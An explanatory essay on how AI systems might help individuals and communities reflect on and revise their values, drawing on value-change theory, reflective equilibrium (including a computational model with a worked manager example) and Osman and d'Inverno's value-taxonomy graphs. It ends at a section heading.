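# How AI can help people and groups deliberate about and revise their values

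## What does it mean to deliberate about and revise a value system?

People and communities sometimes reconsider what matters to them, how much it matters and what it requires of them. Communities often do this when circumstances change and a familiar rule starts producing results that members dislike. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and psychology now study whether AI systems that represent values, or discuss them in ordinary language, could help.

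A manager tells an employee who values honesty to withhold some information from a client until a negotiation ends. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, use this case to show that people compromise on a value for a while and tend to return to it later. The employee may do the same, but the episode may also trouble her enough that she reconsiders what honesty requires. She might ask whether silence deceives a client who has not asked, or whether loyalty to colleagues matters more than she had thought. If she reaches a different answer and can give her reasons for it, her values have changed as well as her conduct.

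Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, describe a group in a similar position. They worked on uHelp, an app that community members use to ask one another for everyday favours. An association of single parents in Barcelona took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. That rule did not suit a community that supports older people, because the older members mostly ask for help and the volunteers mostly give it. That community took fairness to mean that volunteers should share the work evenly. Osman and d'Inverno then imagine the single parents considering this second meaning and deciding that both matter to them.

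### Values, value systems and how they change

Social psychologists have never agreed on a definition of value. Osman and d'Inverno list ten definitions, in which values are variously beliefs, conceptions, principles or convictions. Psychologists agree more on what values do, which is to guide conduct by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable, and that both individuals and groups can hold them. In this shared sense, a value is something that a person or group considers important and uses to guide and judge actions.

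Goals and preferences are narrower than values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found the three words used interchangeably. They propose that a value is general and abstract, a goal is what someone pursues in a given context because of a value, and a preference is a priority among options. The employee can give up the goal of telling the client everything this week without valuing honesty any less.

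A value system is a set of values, together with how its holder interprets each one and weighs it against the others. The single parents and the supporters of older people both list fairness among their values but have different value systems.

Value revision is a change in a value system that its holder makes for reasons. Value drift is a change that happens without the holder considering it. Glass office doors can cause drift. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) describes how they lead people at work to expect transparency and give privacy less weight, which can happen without anyone arguing for either. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, does not distinguish revision from drift in its entry on *value change*. Its examples include education, personal experiences, pandemics and the slow replacement of one generation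 by another. Drift need not be for the worse, and revision and drift can lead to the same new priority. An AI system that only watched how people behave could not tell which had occurred, and it might mistake an employee's temporary compromise for a change of values.

Shalom Schwartz developed the most influential psychological theory of values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and apply across situations, unlike norms and attitudes about particular things. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people, and rank them by importance. Schwartz adds that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions, but notice them when an action they are considering would serve one cherished value and harm another, as in the employee's situation.

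Schwartz identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. For example, power and achievement conflict with benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare. He considers the ten universal because they are based on needs all humans share, such as survival and coordination with others. On this view, as van de Poel (2022) notes in *Understanding value change*, no new values can arise, and people can only change how they rank the ten.

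Many designers of technology reject the closed list. Osman and d'Inverno let values emerge from the people concerned, and their fieldwork gives this approach some support. Doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona started from the four standard principles of medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice), and discussion with them also brought up cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with language models, counted 2,483 distinct values that human users stated outright. But when the researchers sorted the values that the AI expressed, they found an apparent equivalent for every value on Schwartz's list. The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since many specific values can be grouped under a few broad ones. Specific values still matter a good deal to someone revising their values, because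 "pain control" can change a treatment plan in a way that "benevolence" cannot.

Researchers also disagree about how much adults change their values. Van de Poel reports the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values mostly before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. But van de Poel also cites studies suggesting that values can change later in life, after migration, education, terrorist attacks and the financial crisis. If Inglehart is right, an AI system will seldom help an adult reorder their broadest priorities. Adults could still change how they interpret a value, though, and a survey could miss this. The single parents could give the same answer about how important fairness is to them before and after changing their minds about what it requires.

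### How deliberation proceeds, and what it can change

The American philosopher John Dewey gave an account of deliberation that fits both opening cases. As van de Poel and Kudina reconstruct it, a person first reacts to a situation without reflection, and may feel that something is wrong before she can say what. Inquiry begins when she turns this unease into a definite problem. She draws on values from earlier experience but treats them as hypotheses. She interprets them afresh for the case, acts on the result and sees whether it resolves the situation. If it does not, she tries something else, and her values may have changed by the time she faces the next case. The employee might tell the client that there are matters she cannot yet discuss, and find that she can stand by this. She would still value honesty, but her understanding of what it requires would have changed.

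Unease can also fade because people get used to what caused it. Many philosophers therefore look for a more demanding end point, called reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it by adjusting their general principles, background beliefs and judgements about cases until they fit together.

What exactly can change? van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, proposed a taxonomy for designers whose products outlast the values they were designed for. It has five kinds of change:

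- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in the twentieth century in response to environmental problems.
- An existing value becomes relevant to something new, as health did to wind turbines once studies linked their noise to problems among people living nearby.
- A value gains or loses importance, as the safety of cyclists and pedestrians has gained on that of drivers in the design of cars.
- People conceive of a value differently, as when privacy, once mainly a matter of having a room of one's own, comes to mean control over personal data.
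- People specify a value differently, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages and so changed what animal welfare requires of a henhouse, without necessarily changing what animal welfare means.

The taxonomy helps to locate a disagreement. Members of the mutual-help community who quarrel over fairness may all think it equally important but differ about what it is, in which case a debate about priorities would not address their disagreement. Others may agree that fairness means give and take but dispute how to measure it, such as whether a member who often volunteers but is never picked should count as having given. That is a question of specification, and a group can often settle it without changing anything deeper.

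Each of the five changes can happen through revision or drift, and the taxonomy leaves open whether a change is for the better. *Not a Good Fix*, a philosophical paper on value change, distinguishes changes in values from changes in people's convictions about them. Someone who believes that slavery was always wrong will say that abolition changed people's convictions but not the value of freedom. Value revision, as defined above, is a change in what people consider important, and it can occur whether or not there are moral truths. But whether a given revision counts as progress may depend on whether such truths exist.

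### Four tasks for an AI system

An AI system could do several things with the values of the mutual-help community, and the research literature often runs them together.

| Task | What the system works from | What comes out | Do anyone's values change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what someone values | Statements, choices, behaviour | A description of a value system | Not by design |
| Helping someone revise their values | That person's value system, with cases and reasons that bear on it | A value system the person has reconsidered | Yes, if the person finds reason to |
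| Combining many people's values | Individual value systems | One or more group value systems | No |
| Helping a group reach agreement | Members' proposals and objections | Terms that members accept | Possibly |

Tzeng and Dignum, following earlier work by Liscio and colleagues, describe value inference as identifying the values that matter in a setting, estimating how much each matters to each person, and aggregating the results. This process takes people's values as they stand. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, adds agreement as an alternative to aggregation, in which software might support argumentation and negotiation among the members instead of computing a collective value system. Neither scheme treats revision separately, although some of the applications come close to it. Osman describes simulations for trainee firefighters, which could bring the trainees' own value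 systems closer to those of their fire department. A trainee who comes to see why the department ranks its values as it does has revised their own values, whereas one who merely absorbs the ranking through repetition has drifted. A test of how well trainees' values match the department's would not distinguish between the two.

Combining values also differs from discovering what a group values. Van de Poel draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's idea of pluralistic ignorance, in which every member of a group privately rejects a norm but follows it because they think everyone else approves. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, where it is widespread but surveys find little support for it. Software that inferred values from behaviour would attribute to such a group a value few members hold, while software that added up private answers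 would find the opposite. Neither result would by itself change the practice, because each member needs to learn what the others think. Such a group can change its shared values through discussion, without any member changing their mind.

### Why alignment with present values is not enough

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. McKinlay and colleagues divide it into the technical problem of how to get a system to follow given values and the normative problem of which values to give it. They found that the research they reviewed concentrates on the technical problem. Yet solving that problem completely would not answer the mutual-help community's question. An app faithfully aligned with balanced give and take would turn away older people who had nothing to offer in return. That would be correct by the standard its designers gave it, so someone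 has to notice that the standard no longer fits.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) generalizes this observation, arguing that any fixed encoding of values will misfit situations that the AI system itself helps to create, because those situations change what the values mean. For example, once millions of people write with AI, honesty raises questions about authorship that hardly existed before. On this view, retraining on fresh preference data would not help, because people would state their new preferences in the old vocabulary. That last claim seems too strong, since people do coin new moral terms, and a system could then learn from them. But people would still have to coin those terms, so adaptation would still depend on human deliberation.

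Even if an AI system kept an accurate, up-to-date record of what people value, that record would not show which changes they would have good reason to make. Dewey pointed out that desiring something only raises the question of whether it is desirable. McKinlay and colleagues warn that AI systems may also push people's values in an undesirable direction or reinforce outdated ones. A system that adapts to its users while influencing them could end up following changes that it had caused.

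### Value-aware AI and the arrival of language models

Osman, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, proposes value-aware AI as a broader aim than alignment. Osman defines it as AI that identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. The European Union supports this work with about €3.9 million for VALAWAI, a project coordinated by the Spanish National Research Council. The European Innovation Council lists three areas of application: social media moderation, the behaviour of social robots, and decision-making, including medical decisions.

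Osman's definition doesn't require the AI to help anyone change their values, and a system that simply abides by a value system might even entrench it. The requirement to explain is more promising for revision. Osman wants doctors and firefighters to see which values their possible actions would promote, and a doctor who learns that a routine protocol serves one principle but undermines another has something specific to reconsider.

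Much of the work behind this programme is symbolic, meaning that people write down values, the relations between them and the conditions that count as satisfying them in a form that a program can check. Anyone who understands the notation can inspect the result and dispute it, but producing it takes labour and expertise. For example, members of the mutual-help community can agree that fairness means balanced give and take, but, as Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge, engineers must then define the property that the software tests.

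Large language models removed much of that barrier. The employee can describe her situation in her own words, ask what considerations she has missed and object to the reply, without an engineer first having to formalise honesty. In Tzeng and Dignum's terms, this approach is implicit, because the system relies on patterns learned from large collections of text and contains no explicit model of her values that she could inspect and correct. The models' replies also express values. *Values in the Wild* identified 3,307 distinct values expressed by the AI, most prominently practical and epistemic ones, such as concern for usefulness or accuracy. Someone who uses such a system to reconsider their values therefore gets replies that already favour some values over others.

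## When is a change of values an improvement?

A person can have reasons for changing her values and still change them for the worse. Anyone who helps a person or group revise their values, whether a friend, a facilitator or software, therefore relies on some idea of what better values would be. Philosophers have proposed judging a change by whether it makes someone's convictions fit together better, whether it removes errors, and whether it brings her values closer to what she would want if she knew more. Some changes seem impossible to judge by any of these tests, because nobody can properly assess the new values before holding them.

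Suppose a manager has always ranked candour above kindness. In the week of his father's funeral, she told a designer that his report was poor. She was right about the report, but he was badly hurt, and she has begun to doubt her ranking. If she comes to put kindness first, how could she tell whether the change is an improvement?

### Fitting judgements and principles together

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked how anyone could justify the rules of logic. He answered that we test rules and particular inferences against each other, amending a rule if it yields an inference we cannot accept and rejecting an inference if it breaks a rule we will not amend. John Rawls applied this idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium.

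The teaching handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) sets out Rawls's method step by step. A person starts with her moral judgements, which may concern a single case or be as general as "one ought to keep one's promises". She sets aside any she made while she was ignorant of the facts, upset or likely to gain, and any that are hesitant or unstable. Then she proposes principles that would explain the remaining judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one of them, and she continues until no conflict remains. Rawls exempts no judgement from revision, and he doesn't say how to choose whether to revise the judgement or the principle.

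The filtering step could already mislead the manager. She was upset when she first felt that she had wronged the designer, so under the recipe she would ignore that judgement. But the handout points out that people may detect serious wrongs better when they are outraged than when they are calm, and the same might be true of remorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives a similar argument against excluding hesitant judgements. Someone with far-right commitments may feel slightly drawn to equality, and the filter would remove that judgement before any principle could support it.

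Rawls distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person finds principles that match her existing judgements and smooths out small irregularities, as the manager might by adding an exception for funerals. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes what a speaker can already do. In the wide kind, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and her initial judgements may change radically.

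Norman Daniels defends the wide version in *Justice and Justification* (1996), and he includes background theories among the things that have to fit together. For the manager, one such theory might be about how people learn from criticism. Daniels required these theories to have some independent support. If her only reason for believing that blunt criticism helps people learn is that she already thinks bluntness is right, the theory adds no support for her view.

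Critics object that a person who starts with prejudices can make them coherent and keep them. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that confidence in a judgement is no sign of its truth, so a coherent set of judgements could be a fiction. Defenders reply that this objection applies mainly to narrow reflective equilibrium, since people seeking a wide equilibrium must also test their judgements against rival principles, psychology and history. The reply is fair up to a point, but exposure to rival views won't necessarily dislodge a prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that someone with an unwavering commitment to random killing could keep it throughout the process.

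### A formal model of equilibrium

Philosophers argued about these objections for decades without an exact statement of the method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied one that a computer can run. Their model has a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and a fixed list of which sentences imply which others. A person's commitments, *C*, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, *T*, is a set of principles from the same pool. The theory must be consistent, but the commitments may contain contradictions that are not obvious. Three measures determine how good her position is:

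- **Account** is highest when the theory implies exactly her commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts or fails to imply some of them, or implies things that she does not accept.
- **Systematicity** rises with the number of sentences that the theory implies and falls with the number of principles it needs.
- **Faithfulness** falls when she denies or drops any of her initial commitments, *C*₀. Adding new ones costs nothing.

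The overall score is a weighted sum, in which the three weights are not negative and add up to one:

*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = α_A × account(*C*, *T*) + α_S × systematicity(*T*) + α_F × faithfulness(*C* | *C*₀)

The simulated person picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers the score and that the process always ends. They call the result a full equilibrium if no other position scores higher and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

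Their main example uses seven abstract sentences, and the manager's problem can be made to fit it. Suppose two of the sentences are the principles "put kindness first" and "put candour first", and the other five are judgements that these principles bear on as follows.

| Judgement | Kindness first | Candour first |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise people in private | Implies it | Leaves it open |
| It was wrong to criticise the designer that week | Implies it | Implies the opposite |
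| Point out errors that people can still correct | Implies it | Implies it |
| Appraisals should list every weakness | Implies the opposite | Implies it |
| Explain a refused promotion without being asked | Leaves it open | Implies it |

The manager starts out accepting the candour principle and the first three judgements. She contradicts herself, because the candour principle implies that she did not wrong the designer. Beisbart and colleagues ran a case with this structure, using weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Applied to the manager, their result is that she gives up the candour principle, adopts the kindness principle, keeps her three judgements and adds a new one, that appraisals should not list every weakness. This removes the contradiction, which most people would call an improvement.

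But the structure is symmetrical, so a second manager who began with the kindness principle and the last three judgements would settle on putting candour first, with an equally high score, and would conclude that criticising the designer had not been wrong. The objection about starting points therefore holds exactly in this small case.

A third manager, who accepted all five judgements and neither principle, would face a tie that she could break only at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the random choice selects the sentence that represents candour in this example. She adopts it, with privacy as a separate principle, and stops believing that she wronged the designer. Next she drops the privacy principle, because a single principle is more systematic, and finally she stops thinking that criticism should be private. Every step raises her score, although she has learned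 nothing about the designer or about criticism.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments. In 95% of them, the step-by-step method ended at the highest possible score, and 75% of those end points were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. So the method usually finds the most coherent position available, but these results can't show that the position is good.

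The model clarifies the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. How conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. If faithfulness received all the weight, the manager would never gain by giving up a commitment. Nobody has established what the weights should be. Beisbart and colleagues consider fixing them for the method as a whole, varying them by topic or leaving them to the person. The last option would let someone protect a favourite value by choosing convenient weights. The model also treats all commitments as equally strong, so the manager's remorse counts for no more than her views on appraisals, and it has no separate place for background theories. Beisbart and colleagues suggest ways to address both limitations.

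In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled communities whose members were all guaranteed to reach an equilibrium individually, and found that the communities still rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. Each member of a group could therefore improve their values by the standard of coherence while the group remained as divided as before.

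When two people reach different equilibria, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends going back to find where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. That requires a way to judge a single step, and coherence among the results does not provide one.

### Removing errors

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor offers a way to judge a change of values by how it came about. He describes a boy called Pete who screams at his parents, bullies his younger siblings and feels constantly cheated. Pete comes to see that he had been assuming, without putting it into words, that the eldest child is owed more. Once he recognises the assumption he can't endorse it, and his views about what family members owe one another change. Pete is confident that he has grown morally because he knows how his views changed, so he doesn't need to compare his old and new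 outlooks against an independent measure.

The manager may have been making a similar mistake. Perhaps she ranked candour first because she thought being kind to the designer would have meant lying about his report. She then realises she could have waited a week and told him the truth. Her old ranking rested on confusing delay with deceit, and the change removes that confusion. The reverse change could not be a gain in understanding, because she would lose sight of the difference.

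Taylor thinks this is the most common kind of practical reasoning, but he also takes two other kinds of argument from the history of science. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's successors could explain both the cannonball's motion and why it had puzzled the Aristotelians. The manager might similarly discover that her staff have learned to hide their mistakes from her, although she prized candour because she wanted people to speak openly about problems. A view that gives more weight to kindness would explain why her policy kept failing to produce the openness she wanted.

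People can also have reason to give up an outlook when it cannot explain a rival's success. Taylor argues that scientists before Galileo aimed to find humanity's place in a meaningful order and never promised much practical control over nature. Defenders of this older science could dismiss such control as unimportant until modern science achieved so much of it that the dismissal became implausible. Likewise, the manager might dismiss a gentle colleague as soft until she notices that his team reports mistakes earlier than hers.

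All these arguments show that one view is better than another, but leave open whether a third would be better still. They also start from things the person already accepts, so critics suspect that they cannot support radical change. Taylor replies that people are committed to much more than they have put into words. Opponents of votes for women mostly accepted that women were human beings with some claim to equal standing, so they had to argue that women were unfortunately less able, or that the order of things required denying them the vote. Experience and argument could then defeat those claims one by one.

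A harder problem is that people who join a cult also report that their confusion has lifted. Taylor's examples suggest that the person should be able to name the error that the change corrected, and recognise it as an error by standards she held before. Pete can do this, while a convert may only be able to point to a feeling of clarity. People will still sometimes disagree about whether something was an error, and Taylor accepts that they may be unable to settle some disputes by reasoning, especially between distant cultures.

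In *Selected works on Practical Reasoning*, Henry Richardson describes *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) as a theory of how people can reason about their final goals, which many philosophers have thought impossible because deliberation has to start from some end. Richardson replies that people often deliberate by making an end more specific. They add details about when, how or towards whom they will pursue it, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. The manager might specify "be candid" as "tell people what they need to know about their work when they are able to use it". She has then worked out what candour requires of her without deciding whether it matters more than kindness. In van de Poel's taxonomy, this is a change in how she specifies a value.

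People can also dodge a value by specifying it. A timid manager could decide that candour means being honest with people who cannot harm her career. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, an earlier work by Richardson, draws on Aristotle's notion of practical wisdom to explain how to avoid arbitrary specifications. A person should choose the specification that fits best with all her ends, using practised judgment about the situation. If the timid manager also cares about fairness, her version of candour fits badly. If she cares about little besides her career, it may fit rather well, so Richardson's test depends on her having other ends that are worth having.

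### Wanting what a better-informed self would want

The candour-first and kindness-first managers might both change their minds if they knew more. Brandt built a rival to reflective equilibrium on this idea. He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The candour-first manager would have to learn what her bluntness does to people and what happens when nobody points out a dangerous mistake. If she still put candour first, her ranking would be rational by Brandt's test.

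A fully informed person may need different things from an ignorant one, so in the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of someone would want that person to want in their actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The manager's better-informed self might likewise advise her to follow a rule of waiting a day before criticising anyone, though that self would not need the rule.

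In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky extended this approach to all of humanity, asking what a future AI far more capable than people should be built to aim at. He thought people's present wishes were a poor guide because they can rest on mistakes. If someone asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It should act on those extrapolated wishes where they converge, and hold back where they conflict or where the prediction is too uncertain.

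The usual objection is that different ways of idealising a person may give different answers. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that nobody can take in every relevant experience at once from a single neutral point of view. Suppose the manager spends a year with people humiliated by blunt bosses, then a year with the families of patients who died because colleagues were too polite to speak up. Her final ranking may depend on which year came first. To avoid this, she might forget the first year before starting the second, but then no version of her could compare the two. She might instead learn about both from reports, but reports may not convey what the experiences were like.

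Some evidence suggests that order affects even experts' judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the cases' order and wording. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

One reply, already part of Yudkowsky's proposal, is to rely only on the answers that most reasonable idealisations share. Every version of the manager would probably regret choosing the week of a funeral. But the versions might never agree on whether candour or kindness should generally come first, and this standard would then give her no guidance on the question she started with. Someone must also decide which idealisations are reasonable. "More the people they wished to be" is a standard based on present values, so the method cannot be wholly neutral about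 what makes a person better.

### Changes that the earlier self cannot assess

Suppose the manager is considering a long leave to care for her dying mother. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child. Someone who tries to choose by imagining the outcome cannot know what the experience will be like for her, and it may change the preferences she is using to judge it. The manager may come back valuing gentleness in a way she now finds sentimental. Whether that change is an improvement seems to depend on whether she judges it by the values she held before the leave or the ones she holds after it.

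Critics reply that the manager can learn from other people, since many have cared for dying parents and described how it changed them. Paul answers that such reports show how people generally fare, and that a person who decides based on them alone has given up choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. This may help the manager decide about her leave, but it doesn't show whether the values she comes back with are better. Her later approval wouldn't show that either, because people who have been successfully indoctrinated also approve of their new values.

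Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people more often work their way into a value over time than leap from an old self to a new one. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she senses that classical music has something to offer that she cannot yet hear. The student may motivate herself with the thought of a good grade, but she knows that this is not the real reason to listen. Callard calls such provisional reasons proleptic. They differ from the reasons of an ambitious person, who already understands what is good about the success she wants.

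The manager could aspire to kindness in the same way. She might agree to mentor a struggling colleague partly to improve her reputation, while suspecting that patience has a value she does not yet see. If she comes to see it, her later understanding explains what she was trying to learn. But a recruit to a bad cause can also feel that its value will become clear in time. An aspirant at least treats her current understanding as faulty and keeps trying to correct it, so she may discover that the thing she aspired to has no value. Still, whether she has learned to see a value or only acquired a taste depends on whether the thing is valuable, and Callard's account of how people learn cannot settle that by itself.

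Ruth Chang raises another possibility, that neither of the manager's rankings is better. Her usual example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy. Neither career seems better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in one would decide the matter, and it doesn't. Chang says that such options are "on a par", and that this makes a choice hard. More information would not help, because the reasons do not settle which option to choose. A person can then commit to one option, and Chang argues that this commitment gives the person a new reason to favour it.

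If candour and kindness are on a par for the manager, she would be deciding what kind of manager to be when she moved from one to the other, and neither ranking would have been a mistake. John Broome and others think such cases show only that "better than" is vague. A more practical worry is that people could commit themselves to anything and then claim the commitment as a reason for it. Chang answers that commitment creates reasons only after other reasons have failed to settle the choice. The manager could not use a commitment to justify what she said in the week of the funeral, because there were good reasons against saying it.

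### Where the standards agree and where they part

The manager's change can count as an improvement under all four approaches if she drops the false belief that kindness requires lying. Her outlook becomes more coherent, she has removed an error, a better-informed version of her would agree with the change, and she hasn't had to take anything about her future self on trust.

They lead to different conclusions if she softens because she is tired of complaints. She might well form a coherent outlook that includes her new leniency, but Taylor could not point to any error she had overcome. No one knows whether she would still be lenient if she had full information.

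Values can also improve while becoming less coherent. When she first takes her remorse seriously, without any principle to explain it, her values become less coherent. Taylor would count this as progress, because she has stopped ignoring something that mattered. Coherence may therefore be a poor test of the early stages of a revision, when a person has noticed a problem but not yet solved it.

The standards also differ in how much the person can check for herself. The manager can look for contradictions in her own views and decide whether an alleged confusion was real. She can't consult her fully informed self, so anyone who appeals to that self is asking her to trust a prediction. Before a transformative experience, even a correct prediction might not help her, because she couldn't yet appreciate what it described.

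Philosophers who agree on a standard for improvement may still disagree about what meeting it shows. Realists believe that some values are worth having whatever anyone thinks, and that a change is an improvement if it brings a person closer to those values. On this view, coherence, the removal of error and fuller information are only evidence of improvement, and any of them could mislead. Anti-realists deny that values have this independent worth. Some, often called constructivists, hold that a value system is better because it would survive the right kind of reflection. Others think that people who call a change an improvement are expressing their own standards. Rawls wanted to avoid the dispute, and described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

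Taylor rejects the view that values are only attitudes. If he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, he loses only a wish, but if the manager stopped caring whether she hurt people, we would think she had become insensitive. Taylor argues that nobody can make sense of their own life without judgements of this kind. This is an argument about how people have to think, so an anti-realist could accept it and still deny that the judgements describe anything beyond human concerns.

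The disagreement matters most for the two managers who reached opposite equilibria. Unless the two rankings are on a par, a realist will usually say that at least one manager is mistaken, even if neither could find the mistake. A constructivist may say that each manager's value system is the better one for someone with her starting commitments. Scanlon points out that a person can judge two positions equally well justified without becoming a relativist, because that is still a judgement about their merits, just as preferring one would be.

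## How can software represent values so that people can inspect and change them?

To judge whether a change of values is an improvement, people have to compare their old values with their new ones, but few have written down either. The manager who doubted her candour had to reconstruct her old outlook from memory, and members of a community may each remember its old outlook differently. Software could keep a record of a value system that its holders can read, dispute and edit. For a program to use the record too, the record has to connect a word such as "fairness" to something the program can check.

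### From words to tests

Osman and d'Inverno propose a structure called a value taxonomy, a graph that links abstract values to more specific ones and finally to properties that a computer can check. They write it as *V* = (*N*, *E*, *I*), where:

- *N* is the set of nodes. A label node carries a word or phrase, such as "reciprocity". A property node carries a test that a program can run on what people have done.
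- *E* is the set of arrows, each of which leads from a more general node to a more specific one.
- *I* gives the importance of each node, or leaves it undefined.

The graph is directed and acyclic, so no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A node can have several parents. In one example, "equal treatment" sits beneath both "social justice" and "equality". Property nodes can only come at the ends of paths, because a concrete test cannot be more general than the idea it measures. A value system consists of several such taxonomies, one for each main value.

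Osman and d'Inverno leave the scale of importance open. In their examples it runs from −1, for opposition to a value, through 0, for indifference, to 1, for the greatest importance. For uHelp, the app for everyday favours, the taxonomy of fairness looks like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - Test 1: a member's requests are in proportion to her offers of help
      - Test 2: a member's requests are in proportion to the times others chose her to help
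  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - Test 3: volunteers do roughly equal numbers of tasks
    - Fitting reward (no test yet)

The first branch holds the single parents' interpretation of fairness, and the second holds that of the community that supports older people. Osman and d'Inverno added "fitting reward" as an illustration, because some tasks are more demanding than others. This example shows that a value can stay in the graph as a phrase before anyone knows how to measure it.

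### How importance spreads through the graph

A person who says that fairness matters enormously, but that none of its aspects matters much, seems to have contradicted herself. Osman and d'Inverno rule this out with a coherence condition, which requires a parent's importance to be an average of its children's:

*I*(parent) = (sum of the children's importances) ÷ (number of children)

They derive from three requirements that a parent's importance must be some kind of average of its children's. The order of the children must make no difference. If all the children are equally important, the parent must have the same importance. And raising a child's importance must never lower the parent's. Together, these requirements keep the parent's importance between that of its least and most important children. The simple average meets them, but so does giving the parent the importance of its most important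 child.

Few people will put a number on every node, so Osman and d'Inverno wrote a procedure that fills in the rest. It starts at the top of the graph and goes through the nodes repeatedly, applying these rules:

- If a node and all its children have numbers, the procedure checks that the node's number is the average. If it isn't, the procedure reports an error and stops.
- If a node has a number and one child lacks one, the child gets whatever number makes the average correct. With fairness at 0.6 and reciprocity at 0.4, fair treatment must be 0.8. Several children without numbers share the remainder equally, provided that nothing below them has a number.
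- If a node has no number but all its children do, it gets their average. If only some children have numbers, and nothing below the others has one, the node takes the average of the known numbers and passes it on to the remaining children.
- In any other case, the procedure leaves the node until more numbers are available.

It ends when another round adds nothing new.

The error message could prompt someone to reconsider her ratings. A member who rates fairness at 0.9 but reciprocity and fair treatment at 0.3 each would have to work out which ratings she meant. But she might care about some aspect of fairness that the graph doesn't contain. The coherence condition works only if the child values cover everything that the parent value means to her.

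The procedure can also produce ratings that are off the scale. If a member rates fairness at 0.9 and reciprocity at 0, fair treatment has to be 1.8, and the printed version does not check for this. Yet her position is sensible if she thinks reciprocity has no place in her community.

### What a zero means

Each community can have its own version of the general graph, with the same nodes and arrows but its own importance numbers. If a community needs a new reading of a value, it first adds that reading to the general graph. If it considers a reading irrelevant, it sets the importance of that reading to zero in its own version.

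The community that supports older people gives tests 1 and 2 an importance of 0 and test 3 an importance of 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno write that the nodes above test 3 inherit its 0.9, which would make the importance of fairness 0.9. But their printed procedure averages over the whole graph before hiding the zero branches, so reciprocity gets 0, fair treatment gets 0.9, and fairness gets 0.45. A program would have to remove the zero branches before averaging for fairness to get 0.9.

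The same choice affects the single parents once they decide that evenly shared work matters too. They assign 0.8, 0 and 0.7 to the three tests.

| Community | Importance of tests 1, 2 and 3 | Fairness if zeros count | Fairness if zero branches go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting older people | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Single parents, after revising | 0.8, 0, 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The order of the two steps therefore determines which community appears to care more about fairness. Removing the zero branches first seems closer to what the members mean. The supporters of older people said only that one reading of fairness did not apply, not that fairness was half as important to them. If zeros count, their figure also depends on what other communities add to the general graph. If another community needed a third branch that the supporters considered irrelevant, adding it would lower their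 figure from 0.45 to 0.3 even though none of them had changed their minds.

Zeros also affect the score that measures how well a community's conduct matches its values. The program multiplies each test's importance by the degree to which the community satisfies that test, adds the results, and divides by the number of tests. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, test 1 has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while test 3 has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The total is 0.95, and dividing by two gives 0.475. If the irrelevant test 2 stays in the count, it adds nothing to the total but lowers the score by a third, to about 0.32. Osman and d'Inverno describe removing branches as an optional aid to viewing the graph, but it also changes the score. A community that relied on the lower score might change conduct that none of its members objected to.

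### A test that contradicts its label

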